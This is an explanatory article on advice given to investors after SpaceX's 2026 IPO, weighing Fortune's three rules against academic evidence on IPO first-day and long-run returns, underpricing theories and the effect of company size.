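# Advice to investors on trillion-dollar AI listings after SpaceX's 2026 debut, and how well it holds up

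## What happened when SpaceX listed, and what did the experts advise?

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, listed on Nasdaq on June 12, 2026. Its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, was the largest in history. SpaceX sold $75 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. The previous record holder, the Saudi state oil company Saudi Aramco, had raised nearly $26 billion in 2019. Investors expected three very large listings in artificial intelligence (AI). SpaceX, which had bought Musk's AI company xAI in February, was the first, and two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also planned to list. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on November 19.

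A mega-IPO, one that values the company at about $50 billion or more, lets anyone with a brokerage account buy shares in a famous company. In the summer of 2026, fund managers, brokers and financial advisers published a lot of advice on how to approach the next one. On July 22, almost six weeks after SpaceX's listing, Fortune magazine condensed some of it into three rules: do not buy on the first day, follow the revenue, and read the prospectus.

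### How SpaceX's shares reached their buyers

A company that wants to list files a registration statement, usually on a form called the S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, its risks and the terms of the sale. SEC staff check the disclosures and often ask for changes, but the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* stresses that they do not judge whether the shares are worth buying. SpaceX filed its S-1 on May 20, according to Advisor Perspectives' *The Trillion-Dollar Trio Goes Public* (2026). Early readers still lacked basic facts such as the number of shares, which SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) left blank.

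Investment banks, the underwriters of the offering, then ask their clients how many shares they would like and at what price. The banks compile the answers into an order book and use it to recommend an offer price, which investors pay for shares they get before trading begins. The company makes the final decision. It wants a high price because it receives the money. The banks want one too, since their fee is typically a percentage of the sum raised, but they also have to sell every share to clients they will need again. Setting the price somewhat below what investors would pay in the market makes that easier.

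SpaceX took a less common route by giving an expected price of $135 a share on June 4, just as it began its roadshow, the investor presentations that normally help settle the price (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). A week later it confirmed that price for 555,555,555 shares (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). The 23 banks involved also had an option to buy another 83 million shares at $135, which would bring the total to about $86 billion. Because the price was fixed in advance, the order book mattered mainly for deciding who would get shares and how many.

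Banks usually allot most of an IPO to investment funds and wealthy clients. If they expect a share to do well, they usually steer it to their favorite institutions, according to Renaissance Capital's *How to Invest in IPOs?*. SpaceX reserved an unusually large part for individuals, but Fidelity, a large broker, still warned its customers that it might have to hold a lottery, as Fortune (2026) reported on June 8. In the end, every eligible customer who asked for shares at Fidelity, Robinhood, Charles Schwab, SoFi and E-Trade got at least one, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Investors at US Brokers Got at Least One IPO Share* (2026), and individuals worldwide received about 20% of the $75 billion offering, or about $15 billion. They had placed more than $100 billion of orders, according to CBS News' *SpaceX stock soars 19% on first day of trading*, so on average they got at most 15 cents of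 stock for each dollar they had asked for.

Everyone else had to wait for trading to begin and buy from existing shareholders. SpaceX opened at $150 on June 12, rose as high as $176.52 and closed at $160.95, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The first-day return, measured from the $135 offer price to the close, was 19%, but only investors who had been allotted shares at the offer price earned it. Someone who bought at the opening price was up 7% by the close, and someone who bought at the day's high was down almost 9%. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida and an authority on IPOs, told CBS News that the jump was "not a moonshot" but that, if the price held, the gain in dollars would be the largest of any IPO. That gain was about $14 billion on the 555.6 million shares in the main offering.

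Few SpaceX shares were available to trade that day. Family Wealth Report noted that the company's float, the portion of its shares that the public can trade, was below 5%. Founders, employees and early investors in a newly listed company generally sign a lock-up, agreeing not to sell their shares, typically for 180 days, so at first only the shares from the IPO trade. SEC staff warn that this scarcity can drive up the price of a popular stock steeply, and that the price may drop when lock-ups end.

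### Fortune's three rules

Amanda Gerut, an editor at the magazine, wrote the July article, *After SpaceX’s $2 trillion debut, investors are eyeing Anthropic and OpenAI* (Gerut, 2026). It relies on four market professionals, and its case for staying away on the first day combines several of their arguments.

Jeff Barnett, a financial advisor, reasoned that if shares in an IPO are easy to get, more privileged buyers have probably passed on them. Economists call this the winner's curse. Julius Baer, a Swiss bank, credits the economist Kevin Rock with the first formal account of it. In Rock's account, banks ration the attractive offerings but have plenty of shares in the weak ones, so an investor who applies for everything ends up holding mostly the weak ones. This is a reason for caution about allotments at the offer price, but it has little bearing on purchases in the open market, where anyone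 can buy as many shares as they are willing to pay for. It also fits SpaceX poorly, since individuals got far fewer shares than they ordered.

Gerut also objects to the price. Early investors held 12.5 billion SpaceX shares at an average cost of $6.48, so the offer price was about 21 times what they had paid. It also valued the company at about 95 times its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, a multiple known as the price-to-sales ratio. This ratio is the more useful comparison, because what early investors paid over two decades determines their own gains, not how well later buyers will do.

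Avery Marquez, director of investment strategies at the IPO specialist Renaissance Capital, said that better chances to buy often come months after a listing, once the excitement has died down, because a new share stays "unseasoned" for about three years and those are usually its most volatile. Gerut adds that the typical IPO is down about 26% three years after its first close, and that SpaceX spiked within days and then fell back.

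Matt Witheiler of Wellington Management, a large asset manager, still defended public markets. He granted that companies now create more of their value before they list, but he pointed out that no company had a trillion-dollar market value until Apple reached it in 2018, and that eight years later there were 16. This is a reason to own such shares at some point, but not necessarily to buy them on the first day.

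Witheiler is also the main source for the second rule. He treats sales as the test of whether a business is real: "You show me the numbers, and it's obviously real or not." The article's sales figures are for the AI developers. OpenAI's run rate, meaning revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, had passed $25 billion by early 2026, and Anthropic's had reached roughly $47 billion by May. Gerut contrasts them with the companies of the dot-com bubble, which had audiences but no sales. Witheiler adds that the market open to the company has to be "absolutely unbounded", and the example that follows is SpaceX's plan for data centers in orbit. That example conflicts with the rule, because the orbital data centers had no revenue yet and an investor who counts on them is judging a story instead of sales.

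For the third rule, to read the prospectus, Gerut again cited Marquez, who said that it is free and readable but that many ordinary investors look only at the headlines. Headlines about Musk's pay, for example, reported an award worth $1 trillion if he settles a million people on Mars. Readers of the prospectus learned that SpaceX did not expect him to manage it and had set nothing aside for the award, but was giving him the underlying shares anyway. They also learned that Musk keeps control through dual-class shares, in which insiders' shares carry more votes than those sold to the public. According to Gerut, every fund manager who bought SpaceX had read the prospectus.

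At the end of the article, Bryan Wong, a portfolio manager at Osterweis Capital Management, suggests looking at "picks and shovels" companies, which supply infrastructure and tools. Some of them are already public.

### Ten shares, and who gains from the advice

Gerut opens with a story about one of Barnett's clients, who called when SpaceX went public to ask whether Barnett had bought any for the portfolio. Barnett had not, because the company came nowhere close to the client's preset criteria on valuation and governance. The client then asked, "Can we just buy 10 shares?" and Barnett arranged it. Ten shares cost about $1,610 at the first close. Barnett compares the purchase to buying a lottery ticket when the jackpot reaches $1 billion, because the odds are slim but the stake is too small to endanger anything.

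The client apparently did not dispute the reasons for staying out, but the ten shares eased the fear of missing out, which arguments about valuation do little to relieve. Gerut calls this fear the most expensive force in the market that summer and traces it partly to the chip maker Nvidia, where $10,000 invested a decade earlier had grown to roughly $1.8 million. One client is only an anecdote, but there were other signs of this fear. Maruf reported for CNN in *By the numbers* that buy orders on the first day caused outages at Robinhood. InvestmentNews, a trade publication for advisers, reported in *IPO scarcity rush is a trap* (2026) that by late June financial advisers were getting a rush of calls from clients who wanted SpaceX, Anthropic or OpenAI shares immediately.

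Some of Gerut's experts have a business interest in what they recommend. Wellington Management's profile *Matthew Witheiler* lists him as head of late-stage growth, the team that invests in companies before they list. That team benefits when public investors later pay a good price for its holdings, and Wellington Management's *Taking private companies beyond the "finish line"* advertises the firm's ability to take companies public. Witheiler may well be right that plenty of value remains after a listing, but a seller would also want buyers to believe that. Marquez's firm is in the business of IPO research and gains when investors study new listings closely. Wong runs a strategy for small, growing companies and recommends a field where he looks for stocks himself. Barnett's position is harder to assess because Gerut names no firm for him.

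### What other advisers recommended that summer

Few advisers argued for rushing in. Michael Landsberg, chief investment officer of a wealth management firm, wrote on June 15 that much of the easy money had gone to earlier investors and that "we wouldn't be rushing to buy", as InvestmentNews' *After SpaceX, more mega-IPOs are on deck* (2026) reported. Landsberg also thought that trillion-dollar IPOs had no precedent, though Heiskell and Berger point out in *SpaceX IPO* that Saudi Aramco listed at only a slightly lower value. Todd Ahlsten of Parnassus Investments was more cautious than Landsberg and thought his firm was very unlikely to take part at all. He wanted to know how durable these companies' advantages were and how much future growth the price already included, and he expected the shortage of tradable shares to encourage panic buying. Analysts at the bank Truist found that more than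 half of 30 sizable technology IPOs had lost money a year after trading began, a result that CBS News cited on the day of the debut.

Fortune returned to the subject within a week, when Forsdick (2026) recommended Gerut's rules in *The IPO hype cycle returns*. By then SpaceX had lost about $1 trillion of market value from its high. The article adds little support for the rules, since it is one Fortune editor agreeing with another after the price had already fallen.

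Advisers disagreed more about what SpaceX was worth. *SpaceX jumps 19% in debut, but hurdles lie ahead*, from the research firm Morningstar, gives an estimate of $780 billion, or $63 a share, less than half the offer price, although Morningstar's analyst Nicolas Owens expected the shares to hold up or even climb for a time. An investor who accepts that estimate should wait for a much lower price rather than for a particular date. The asset manager Neuberger Berman was more favorable. In its *CIO Weekly Perspectives*, it preferred a multiple of 25 times expected 2027 sales to one of 94 times past revenue. The lower multiple uses enterprise value, which is market value plus debt minus cash. At a value near $1.77 trillion, it implies 2027 revenue of roughly $70 billion, almost four times the 2025 figure. SpaceX looks expensive on either measure, but much less so on expected revenue. In August,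 Advisor Perspectives urged advisers to separate the businesses, which are substantial, from entry prices that assume a great deal.

The experts also differed on what to do instead of buying early. Yves Bonzon, chief investment officer of Julius Baer, recommended patience but warned against avoiding IPOs altogether. He argued that a small number of companies account for nearly all the wealth that shares have created over the long run, and that some of the next ones are listing now. The bank adds that larger IPOs with substantial revenue have historically done about as well as the market, a less grim precedent for a company like SpaceX than Gerut's 26%. Heiskell and Berger, two Wellington strategists writing after SpaceX's first lock-up expired in August, suggested that investors seeking growth might consider private companies close to listing, an area in which Wellington sells its services.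 *Orbit Shift* (2026), from the active fund manager ClearBridge, stressed the value of active management.

Most of this guidance is sensible but hard to act on. A new share that falls after its first close has not necessarily done worse than the rest of the market, and a record made up mostly of much smaller companies may not apply to one worth $1.77 trillion. Marquez's advice to wait some months leaves open how many, and whether a big first-day jump is a reason to wait longer. Revenue shows that customers are paying, but it is unclear how much that revenue is worth when a company has to spend heavily on computing to earn it. It is also unclear what in the prospectus should have changed the minds of the fund managers who bought SpaceX at $135, if they had all read it.

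## Do newly listed shares do worse than the market?

On average they do, though small companies account for almost all of the shortfall. The standard evidence is finance professor Jay Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2025), which follows 9,181 companies that listed in the United States between 1980 and 2023. He leaves out banks, property trusts, shares priced below $5 and a few other special cases. Every remaining company counts equally in his averages, so a software maker worth $100 million affects them as much as Facebook does.

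### A shortfall of about 5% a year

The average IPO in this group rose 18.9% on its first day. Investors who bought at the first close and held for three years earned an average of 19.4%, including dividends. The US stock market returned 39.6% over the same periods, so the average market-adjusted return, the share's return minus the market's, was −20.2 percentage points. Investors who bought at the offer price earned 36.5%, about 3 points less than the market.

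It is tempting to divide 20.2 by three and conclude that new shares lag by almost 7 points a year, but returns compound, so Ritter compares final wealth instead. A dollar in the average IPO grew to $1.194, and a dollar in the market grew to $1.396. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.855, which means that the IPO investor ended up with 14.5% less money. The average holding period was 2.8 years, because some companies left the exchange early and the newest had not reached their third anniversary when the data ended. The yearly figure is therefore:

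(1.194 / 1.396)^(1/2.8) = 0.946

The average IPO trailed the market by about 5.4% a year. The newest averages, in Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), include companies that listed in 2024 and are nearly the same. The 9,253 IPOs covered returned an average of 19.1% over three years, 20.5 points less than the market.

The lag varies with time since listing. Ritter also compares new shares, period by period, with established companies of the same market value. The average IPO kept pace for its first six months, then fell behind by 5.6 points in the second half-year, 7.9 points in the second year and 3.4 points in the third, before edging ahead in the fourth. It kept pace at first because of IPOs in the 1990s, which were 6.3 points ahead after six months. Companies that listed from 2000 on fell behind by 9.3 points in the first six months, 7.4 in the next six and 5.8 in the second year,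 then roughly kept up.

This gives Fortune's first rule some support, but it suggests waiting longer than the months Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital had in mind. An investor who waited six months to buy the average IPO since 2000 avoided the worst stretch but then had another year and a half of returns that lagged the market. However, most of the companies in these averages were small, and the timing may differ for a large company's shares.

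### How much size matters

Results differ considerably depending on a company's sales in the year before listing. The table gives Ritter's results, measured from the first closing price, with sales in 2024 dollars.

| Annual sales before listing | Number of IPOs | Average three-year return | Average market-adjusted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 1,743 | −15.7% | −51.7 points |
| $10 million to $20 million | 645 | −1.0% | −36.5 points |
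| $20 million to $50 million | 1,392 | 14.6% | −28.2 points |
| $50 million to $100 million | 1,388 | 27.1% | −15.4 points |
| $100 million to $500 million | 2,562 | 40.0% | −1.7 points |
| $500 million or more | 1,451 | 31.3% | −4.7 points |
| $1 billion or more (also counted in the row above) | 835 | 32.2% | −1.8 points |

Companies with sales below $100 million accounted for 56% of the IPOs and, by these figures, about 94% of the total shortfall. The 835 companies with sales of at least $1 billion trailed the market by only 1.8 points, or about half a percent a year by Ritter's conversion. In an August 2026 interview for Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026), Ritter gave newer figures, in which companies with sales below $100 million trailed the market by 34.3 points and larger ones by 3.2. He thought this made sense because a company without much commercial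 success is less likely to be a good investment.

Some reports on large listings don't make clear how small that gap is. A few days before SpaceX's debut, Yu (2026) wrote in *Analysis of 45 Years of U.S. Large-Cap IPOs* that returns are generally poor for people who buy in the market after a listing. That is a fair description of small IPOs, but for companies with $1 billion in sales, "slightly below the market" would be more accurate.

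Large technology companies did better still. With 1999 and 2000 listings excluded, 963 technology companies with sales above $100 million returned 53.1% over three years, beating the market by 13.7 percentage points. Even the 417 that were losing money when they listed beat it by 11.1 points. SpaceX and the AI developers have more in common with this group than with the average IPO, so it is the most encouraging precedent in Ritter's tables for buyers at the first close.

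This result leaves out 1999 and 2000, though, the height of the dot-com bubble and two disastrous years for technology listings. Across technology companies of all sizes, the average market-adjusted return is −5.1 points without those years and −12.6 points with them. Of the 3,320 technology companies, 631 listed in those two years, and the difference between the averages implies that they lost about two-thirds of their value in three years.

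Ritter reports the effect of excluding the bubble years only for technology companies as a whole, but his other figures suggest that it matters less for large companies. Subtracting one set of his averages from another shows that the 202 companies of every kind that listed in 1999 and 2000 with sales above $100 million lost roughly 14%, while the market lost about 20%. Companies with that level of sales and venture capital backing, many of them in technology, beat the market by 12.2 percentage points with the bubble years included. So the advantage of large growth companies probably doesn't come only from leaving those years out.

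The years 1999 and 2000 are still relevant, because an investor in 2026 cannot know whether the AI boom will later look like another period to exclude. SpaceX's price is also a reason for caution. The company listed at about 95 times its 2025 sales, and Ritter told Charles Schwab that IPOs priced above 40 times sales have tended to disappoint.

SpaceX is far larger than any company in this record. According to Ritter, the median company to go public since 1980 was worth $339 million at its first close, in 2025 dollars. All 9,343 IPOs from 1980 to 2025 were together worth $12.5 trillion at their first close, and SpaceX, at just over $2 trillion, is worth about a sixth of that. Averages that count each company equally are also weighted heavily towards small listings from the 1990s. Dimensional's *IPOs*, a study by an American fund manager, counts 420 listings a year from 1991 to 2000 but only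 120 a year from 2001 to 2018, when the average offering was almost three times as large.

There is less evidence on the very largest IPOs, and it is less reassuring. In Portfolio Adviser's *Dimensional's Meinke*, the same fund manager reports that three-quarters of the largest US IPOs of the past 20 years, including Facebook, Visa, Uber and Airbnb, trailed the market in their first 12 months. The median shortfall was 33%. This is compatible with Ritter's figures, which are averages over three years, because a median can differ from an average and a share can do badly in its first year but recover by its third. Dimensional has an interest in the finding, since it sells funds that favor cheap, profitable companies over expensive, unprofitable ones. But the figure does suggest that investors have usually had a better chance to buy famous new shares later in the first year.

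### Is the median IPO really down 26%?

Gerut says the median IPO loses 26% in three years but gives no source. The insurer and fund manager Nationwide (2026) gave the same figure in a note published five weeks earlier, but for 25 prominent technology companies after one year. The two figures may be unrelated. If Gerut's figure came from a list like Nationwide's, it would be weak evidence of how the typical IPO performs over three years.

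Ritter's tables show how widely returns were spread across 8,883 IPOs from 1975 to 2020. Of these, 3,876 were by companies with sales of $100 million or more.

| Three-year return from the first close | All IPOs | Sales of $100 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of more than 50% | 37.5% | 24.5% |
| Loss of up to 50%, or no gain | 21.6% | 22.6% |
| Gain of up to 50% | 14.7% | 19.2% |
| Gain of 50% to 100% | 9.7% | 13.5% |
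| Gain of 100% to 200% | 8.5% | 11.4% |
| Gain of more than 200% | 8.0% | 8.9% |

Gerut's 26% figure is believable for IPOs as a whole. About 59% of them lost money, so the median company did too. If returns are spread evenly within each band, the median return is a loss of about 21%, which is not far from 26%. Including later listings would make that loss larger, since the 311 companies that listed in 2021 lost 49% on average.

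Larger companies did better, however. Only 47% of those with sales of $100 million or more lost money, and the same method puts their median gain at about 8%. The typical IPO's loss of a quarter after three years reflects much smaller businesses, so it is the wrong figure to expect for a company like SpaceX. A gain of 8% is still poor when the market's average three-year return was close to 40%, and one in four of the larger companies lost more than half its value. Some of this shortfall is not specific to IPOs, because a stock index owes much of its return to a few big winners and the typical established share tends to trail it too.

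The median and the average are far apart because a share can lose at most 100% but can gain many times that. The average return for these 8,883 IPOs was 23.7%, although most of them lost money. The 711 companies that gained more than 200% added at least 25 points to that average, even if each is assigned the lowest return in its band. Had those 711 broken even, the average return would have been negative. The same gap appears in a smaller sample, Truist's study of 30 IPOs, which gained 14% on average in their first year while the median lost 9%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Is About to IPO* (2026). A few winners, including Zoom, Palantir and Arm, pulled up the average.

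For someone choosing a single share, the median return is a better guide than the average to what will probably happen. Someone who bought a little of every IPO would earn the average, but only because they would own the rare winners.

### Enzo Biochem and Abgenix

In Fortune, Gerut uses two of those rare winners, the biotechnology companies Abgenix and Enzo Biochem, as warnings. Gerut calls their debuts "stellar", citing gains of 2,071% for Abgenix and 2,445% for Enzo Biochem, and writes that both shares then cooled, while patient investors in Moderna earned the fifth-highest return among 1,020 life-science IPOs.

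Both figures are measured from the first day's close, and the notes in Ritter's tables show that they are returns over three years, not first-day gains. An investment of $1,000 in Enzo Biochem at its first close in June 1980 had grown to more than $25,000 three years later. The same investment in Abgenix, which listed in July 1998, grew to almost $22,000. Both rank among the top three life-science IPOs by that measure, with Moderna fifth. In all three cases, the investors who did well bought by the end of the first day and held on.

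The corrected example counts against a rule of never buying on the first day, but it gives little support for buying then. Venture-backed life-science companies returned an average of only 8.7% over three years, trailing the market by almost 25 percentage points. Those without venture backing averaged 33.7%, but there were only 202 of them, and two, Enzo Biochem and New River Pharmaceutical, accounted for about 20 of those 33.7 points. Nobody could reliably have picked those two out in advance. Three years may also be too short to identify the winners. Ritter told Charles Schwab that Apple trailed the market for its first 22 years as a public company.

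### Do IPOs lag because they are IPOs?

Economists agree that the average new share has trailed the market. They disagree about whether being new has anything to do with it.

Ritter drew attention to the pattern in 1991 with a study of companies that listed between 1975 and 1984. They did substantially worse than similar established companies over three years, and those that listed in the busiest years did worst. He suggested that investors are periodically too optimistic about young growth companies and that companies take advantage by listing then. *The New Issues Puzzle* (1995), by Tim Loughran and Ritter, extended the finding to listings from 1970 to 1990 and to public companies that sold additional shares. The IPO companies returned only 5% a year over five years. To end up with the same wealth, an investor would have had to put 44% more money into companies that issued shares than into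 companies of the same size that did not. If Ritter's explanation is right, the market repeatedly overprices new shares, and an investor gains by avoiding them.

Alon Brav and Paul Gompers objected to the comparison in *Myth or Reality?* (1997). Most IPOs are small growth companies, whose shares are expensive relative to book value (what a company owns minus what it owes, according to its accounts). Such shares have often had poor returns, however long they have been listed. Brav and Gompers studied more than 4,300 IPOs up to 1992 and found that companies of similar size and book value that had not issued shares did just as badly. Venture-backed IPOs did not lag significantly, though the smallest companies without venture backing did. On this view, an investor gains nothing by avoiding new shares and buying other small growth companies instead.

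Ritter now also reports a style-adjusted return, which tests this objection. He matches each IPO with a company of similar market value and book value that has been public for at least five years and has not recently sold new shares, then subtracts that company's return from the IPO's. The average shortfall drops from 20.2 percentage points to 8.8, and for technology companies it falls to 0.2. So more than half of the average shortfall comes from the kind of company that lists.

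Nearly all of the remaining shortfall comes from the IPOs of 1999, 2000 and 2020 to 2023. The other 7,757 IPOs finished almost exactly level with their style matches. IPOs from the 1980s beat their matches by 2.2 points, and those from 1990 to 1998 came out level. The 856 IPOs of 1999 and 2000 trailed by 58.9 points. Those of 2001 to 2019 were less than 1 point behind, and those of 2020 to 2023 were about 57 points behind, calculated from Ritter's results for each year. Brav and Gompers were right about the period they studied, but their explanation does not cover the companies that listed during and just after the two great booms since.

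Other researchers have tried to remove the effect of company type statistically. They test how much of new shares' returns can be explained by the returns of the market, small companies and cheap companies, sometimes adding profitability and investment, and check whether a shortfall remains. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dismal Track Record of IPOs* (2022) describes a study that found a remaining shortfall, concentrated in small companies. Venture-backed IPOs did not differ significantly from mature companies. Brav and Gompers had found something similar, and these results give little reason to expect a large, venture-backed company to lag merely because it is new.

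Paul Schultz gives a reason to doubt that investors should simply stay away during booms in *Pseudo Market Timing and the Long-Run Underperformance of IPOs* (2003). He argues that companies' tendency to list after prices have risen can alone make IPOs appear to lag the market, even if every one was fairly priced and nobody could have predicted the fall.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that each year's new shares are equally likely to beat the market by 10 points or to trail it by 10. One company lists in the first year. If it beats the market, nine companies list in the second year, and if it trails, only one does. The two years can go four ways, all equally likely.

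| First year, second year | Average per company | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Good, good | +10 | +10 |
| Good, bad | −8 | 0 |
| Bad, good | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, bad | −10 | −10 |
| Average of the four | −2 | 0 |

Every share was a fair bet, yet the average return is negative when each company counts equally. The largest group of listings always follows a good year, and half the time the next year is bad. A second good year cannot make up for this, because it only adds more winners to an average that was already positive. Averaging returns by calendar period instead of by company removes the bias. Schultz simulated the market with data from 1973 to 1997 and found that new listings would usually appear to do worse than the market even if they were fairly priced.

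Some later evidence favors him. Gompers and Josh Lerner studied 3,661 IPOs from 1935 to 1972 in *The Really Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (2003). They found some signs of a lag when they followed each company from its listing, but by calendar period the IPOs returned as much as the market. However, Magnus Dahlquist and Frank de Jong concluded in *Pseudo Market Timing* (2008) that the effect was unlikely to explain the long-run lag. Loughran and Ritter had raised a different objection to calendar averages in 2000. If companies list in large numbers when investors are too optimistic, the mispricing is in the busy periods, and a method that gives busy and quiet months equal weight will tend to miss it.

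In Ritter's yearly results, IPOs trailed the market in 31 of the 44 listing years from 1980 to 2023. A rough calculation that gives each year equal weight reduces the average shortfall from 20 percentage points to about 13, and nearly half of what remains comes from 2020 to 2023. Someone who puts the same amount into IPOs every year would be closer to the 13-point shortfall, while someone who buys more when more are on offer would be closer to 20. Even the busiest years for listings were not a reliable warning of poor returns. The 677 companies that listed in 1996, the most of any year, trailed a soaring market by 57 points but beat their style matches by 7.

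## Does strong first-day demand predict long-run returns?

Strong first-day demand predicts long-run returns only weakly. Shares that rose more than about 60% on their first day have tended to do badly afterwards, but a moderate gain like SpaceX's 19% has not been a bad sign. A very high price relative to sales has been a better warning, and so has a year in which the typical IPO rises sharply.

### Four measures of demand

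Banks can measure demand before a share trades by adding up the orders. By June 11, the day before SpaceX's debut, investors had ordered more than $250 billion of its shares, roughly three and a half to four times the amount on sale, according to sources in Irish Sun's *SpaceX IPO draws massive investor interest, sources say*. These orders overstate demand by an unknown amount because they are not binding, and investors who expect to get only a fraction of their order have a reason to ask for more than they want. Orders can also understate demand, since some people who get few shares buy more later. One man interviewed in To Vima's *SpaceX, Now Worth $2.1 Trillion, Pulls Off Goldilocks Debut* asked for ten shares and got one. He thought the valuation "a little over the top" but planned to buy more.

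A second sign of demand is the final price. Most companies publish a price range before the roadshow and set the price at the end, so an offer price above the range means investors were keener than the banks had expected. SpaceX published no range, only a fixed price of $135, which Metrobank's *SpaceX plans to price record-setting IPO at $135 per share, source says* called extremely unusual at that stage. The company had already met with investors, so it had some idea of what they would pay. Some wanted a valuation of $1.5 trillion or less, or roughly $115 a share, according to Marianas Variety's *SpaceX sets $135 price for blockbuster IPO, upending Wall Street convention*. Renaissance Capital's *SpaceX sets terms for record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) raised the possibility that large investors had already committed. SpaceX then kept the price at $135 even when orders reached several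 times the supply.

SpaceX's first-day return, the measure that gets the most attention, was ordinary. By Ritter's count, the average US IPO from 1980 to 2025 rose 19.0% on its first day, and the median rose 7.0%. Companies with sales above $500 million averaged 13.3% from 2001 on, but technology companies that listed in 2025 averaged 33.4%. Bankers typically aim for a gain of 20% to 30%. In dollars, however, SpaceX's gain of about $14 billion was more than the $13.1 billion from all 90 IPOs that Ritter counted in 2025.

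Trading volume was high but not extreme for an offering of this size. More than 510 million SpaceX shares, worth about $84 billion, changed hands on the first day, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *SpaceX IPO draws heavy first-day demand*. That is about 92% of the 555.6 million shares in the main offering. For US companies that listed from 2001 to 2025, Ritter's average is 72% among those that rose between 10% and 60% on the first day and 119% among those that rose more than 60%. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of SpaceX shares traded by mid-afternoon was ten times the number traded in the AI chip maker Cerebras's whole first day, but this mostly reflects how many shares SpaceX sold.

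Volume is also an ambiguous measure, because every purchase is also a sale. The same share can trade many times in a day, so a figure of 92% does not mean that 92% of the investors who got shares sold them.

### Why banks set offer prices low

When a share jumps on its first day, the company has sold it for less than buyers were willing to pay a few hours later. Economists have several explanations for why companies accept this, and those explanations imply different later returns for the share.

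Rock's winner's curse, the idea behind Barnett's warning, is also a theory of why IPOs are priced low. Suppose half of all IPOs rise 50% on their first day and the other half fall 10%, for an average gain of 20%. An ordinary investor applies for $1,000 of shares in one IPO of each kind. Better-informed investors crowd into the good one and avoid the bad one, so the ordinary investor gets only $200 of the good one, making $100, and the full $1,000 of the bad one, losing $100. This investor only breaks even, although the average IPO rose 20%. Rock argued that companies need ordinary investors to fill their offerings, so they have to price IPOs low enough, on average, for those investors to break even.

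Evidence from countries where a lottery decides who gets shares has supported the theory. A 1989 study of 66 Singapore IPOs by Francis Koh and Terry Walter found an average first-day return of 27%, which fell to 1% after they allowed for an applicant's chance of getting any shares. In Britain, Mario Levis found a smaller effect in 123 offerings, where the average gain of 8.6% fell to about 5% or less for small and medium-sized applications.

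In the United States, where banks choose who gets shares, the evidence is mixed. Hanley and Wilhelm (1995) found that institutions could not use any information advantage to avoid overpriced offerings, which counts against Rock's account. Aggarwal, Prabhala and Puri (2002) found that institutions earned more than individuals on their allotments, mainly because banks gave them more of the shares most likely to rise.

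SpaceX's listing shows why ease of access can be a poor guide. American brokers gave many customers far fewer shares than they had requested, but British investors who applied for up to $2,700, or 20 shares, received all of them, according to the British broker interactive investor. An applicant's success therefore depended partly on where they lived and how much they asked for.

Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt offered a different explanation in 1989. A fund that thinks a share is worth $25 has no reason to admit it if the bank will then charge $25. To get honest answers, the bank gives the most shares to investors who bid high and keeps the offer price below what they said they would pay. This implies that banks will raise the price only part of the way when demand is strong. Kathleen Hanley documented this pattern in 1993 and called it partial adjustment. It still appears in Ritter's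 figures for 1980 to 2025. Shares priced below the planned range rose 3% on the first day, those priced within it rose 12%, and those priced above it rose 50%.

Direct tests of this theory need confidential order books, and two studies of European banks reached different conclusions. Francesca Cornelli and David Goldreich found that investors who named a maximum price, which helps a bank set the offer price, received 19% larger allotments than those who asked for shares without naming one. Tim Jenkinson and Howard Jones examined 27 IPOs at another bank and found no such reward. Banks can also ask hundreds of investors what they think, so it is hard to believe that they have to give up 50% to find out.

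Optimism is a third possible cause. A company would like to sell directly to any individuals willing to overpay, but everyone in an IPO pays the same offer price, and selling too many shares at once would push the price down. The banks can instead allot shares to institutions, which gradually sell them to these optimists. The institutions demand a discount because the optimism may fade before they finish selling. If this explanation is right, even the offer price is more than the company is worth, and the share price falls once the optimists are disappointed. This can happen only if skeptics find it hard to sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

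If Rock or Benveniste and Spindt are right, the first closing price is fair, and someone who buys at it should earn normal returns whether the share has just risen 5% or 50%. Only the optimism theory predicts poor returns after a strong first day. It also seems to fit SpaceX best. Individual investors began the day with about $85 billion of unfilled orders, and SpaceX had little need to reward investors for revealing what they would pay, because it fixed its price before the roadshow.

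### What happened to first-day winners

The most useful study for judging a debut like SpaceX's is *The Persistence of IPO Mispricing and the Predictive Power of Flipping* (1999), by Laurie Krigman, Wayne Shaw and Kent Womack. They sorted 1,232 larger US IPOs from 1988 to 1995 by first-day return and followed them for a year. Shares that did well on the first day generally kept outperforming those that did badly, but shares that rose more than 60% on the first day had the worst returns of all. SpaceX's 19% gain would have put it among the shares that did well without rising that much.

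Krigman, Shaw and Womack also found that shares large investors sold heavily on the first day did poorly, while those they mostly kept beat comparable investments by about 1.5 percentage points a month over the next six months. This suggests that whether large funds were the main sellers of SpaceX shares on June 12 matters more than how many shares traded, and total volume doesn't show who sold.

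Other researchers found that strong first days came before weak returns, at least over longer periods. In Ritter's 1991 study of 1,526 IPOs, the companies with the highest first-day returns tended to do worst over the next three years, but the tendency was mild. *Are IPOs Really Underpriced?* (2004), by Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Bhaskaran Swaminathan, compared the offer prices of more than 2,000 IPOs from 1980 to 1997 with the prices of similar listed companies. It found that the median offer price was 14% to 50% too high, depending on the comparison companies chosen. The most overpriced IPOs rose more on the first day and then had lower long-run returns.

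If they are right, the high valuation is the real problem, and the first-day return is largely a symptom of it. Investors can check a valuation before trading begins, and SpaceX's was already very high.

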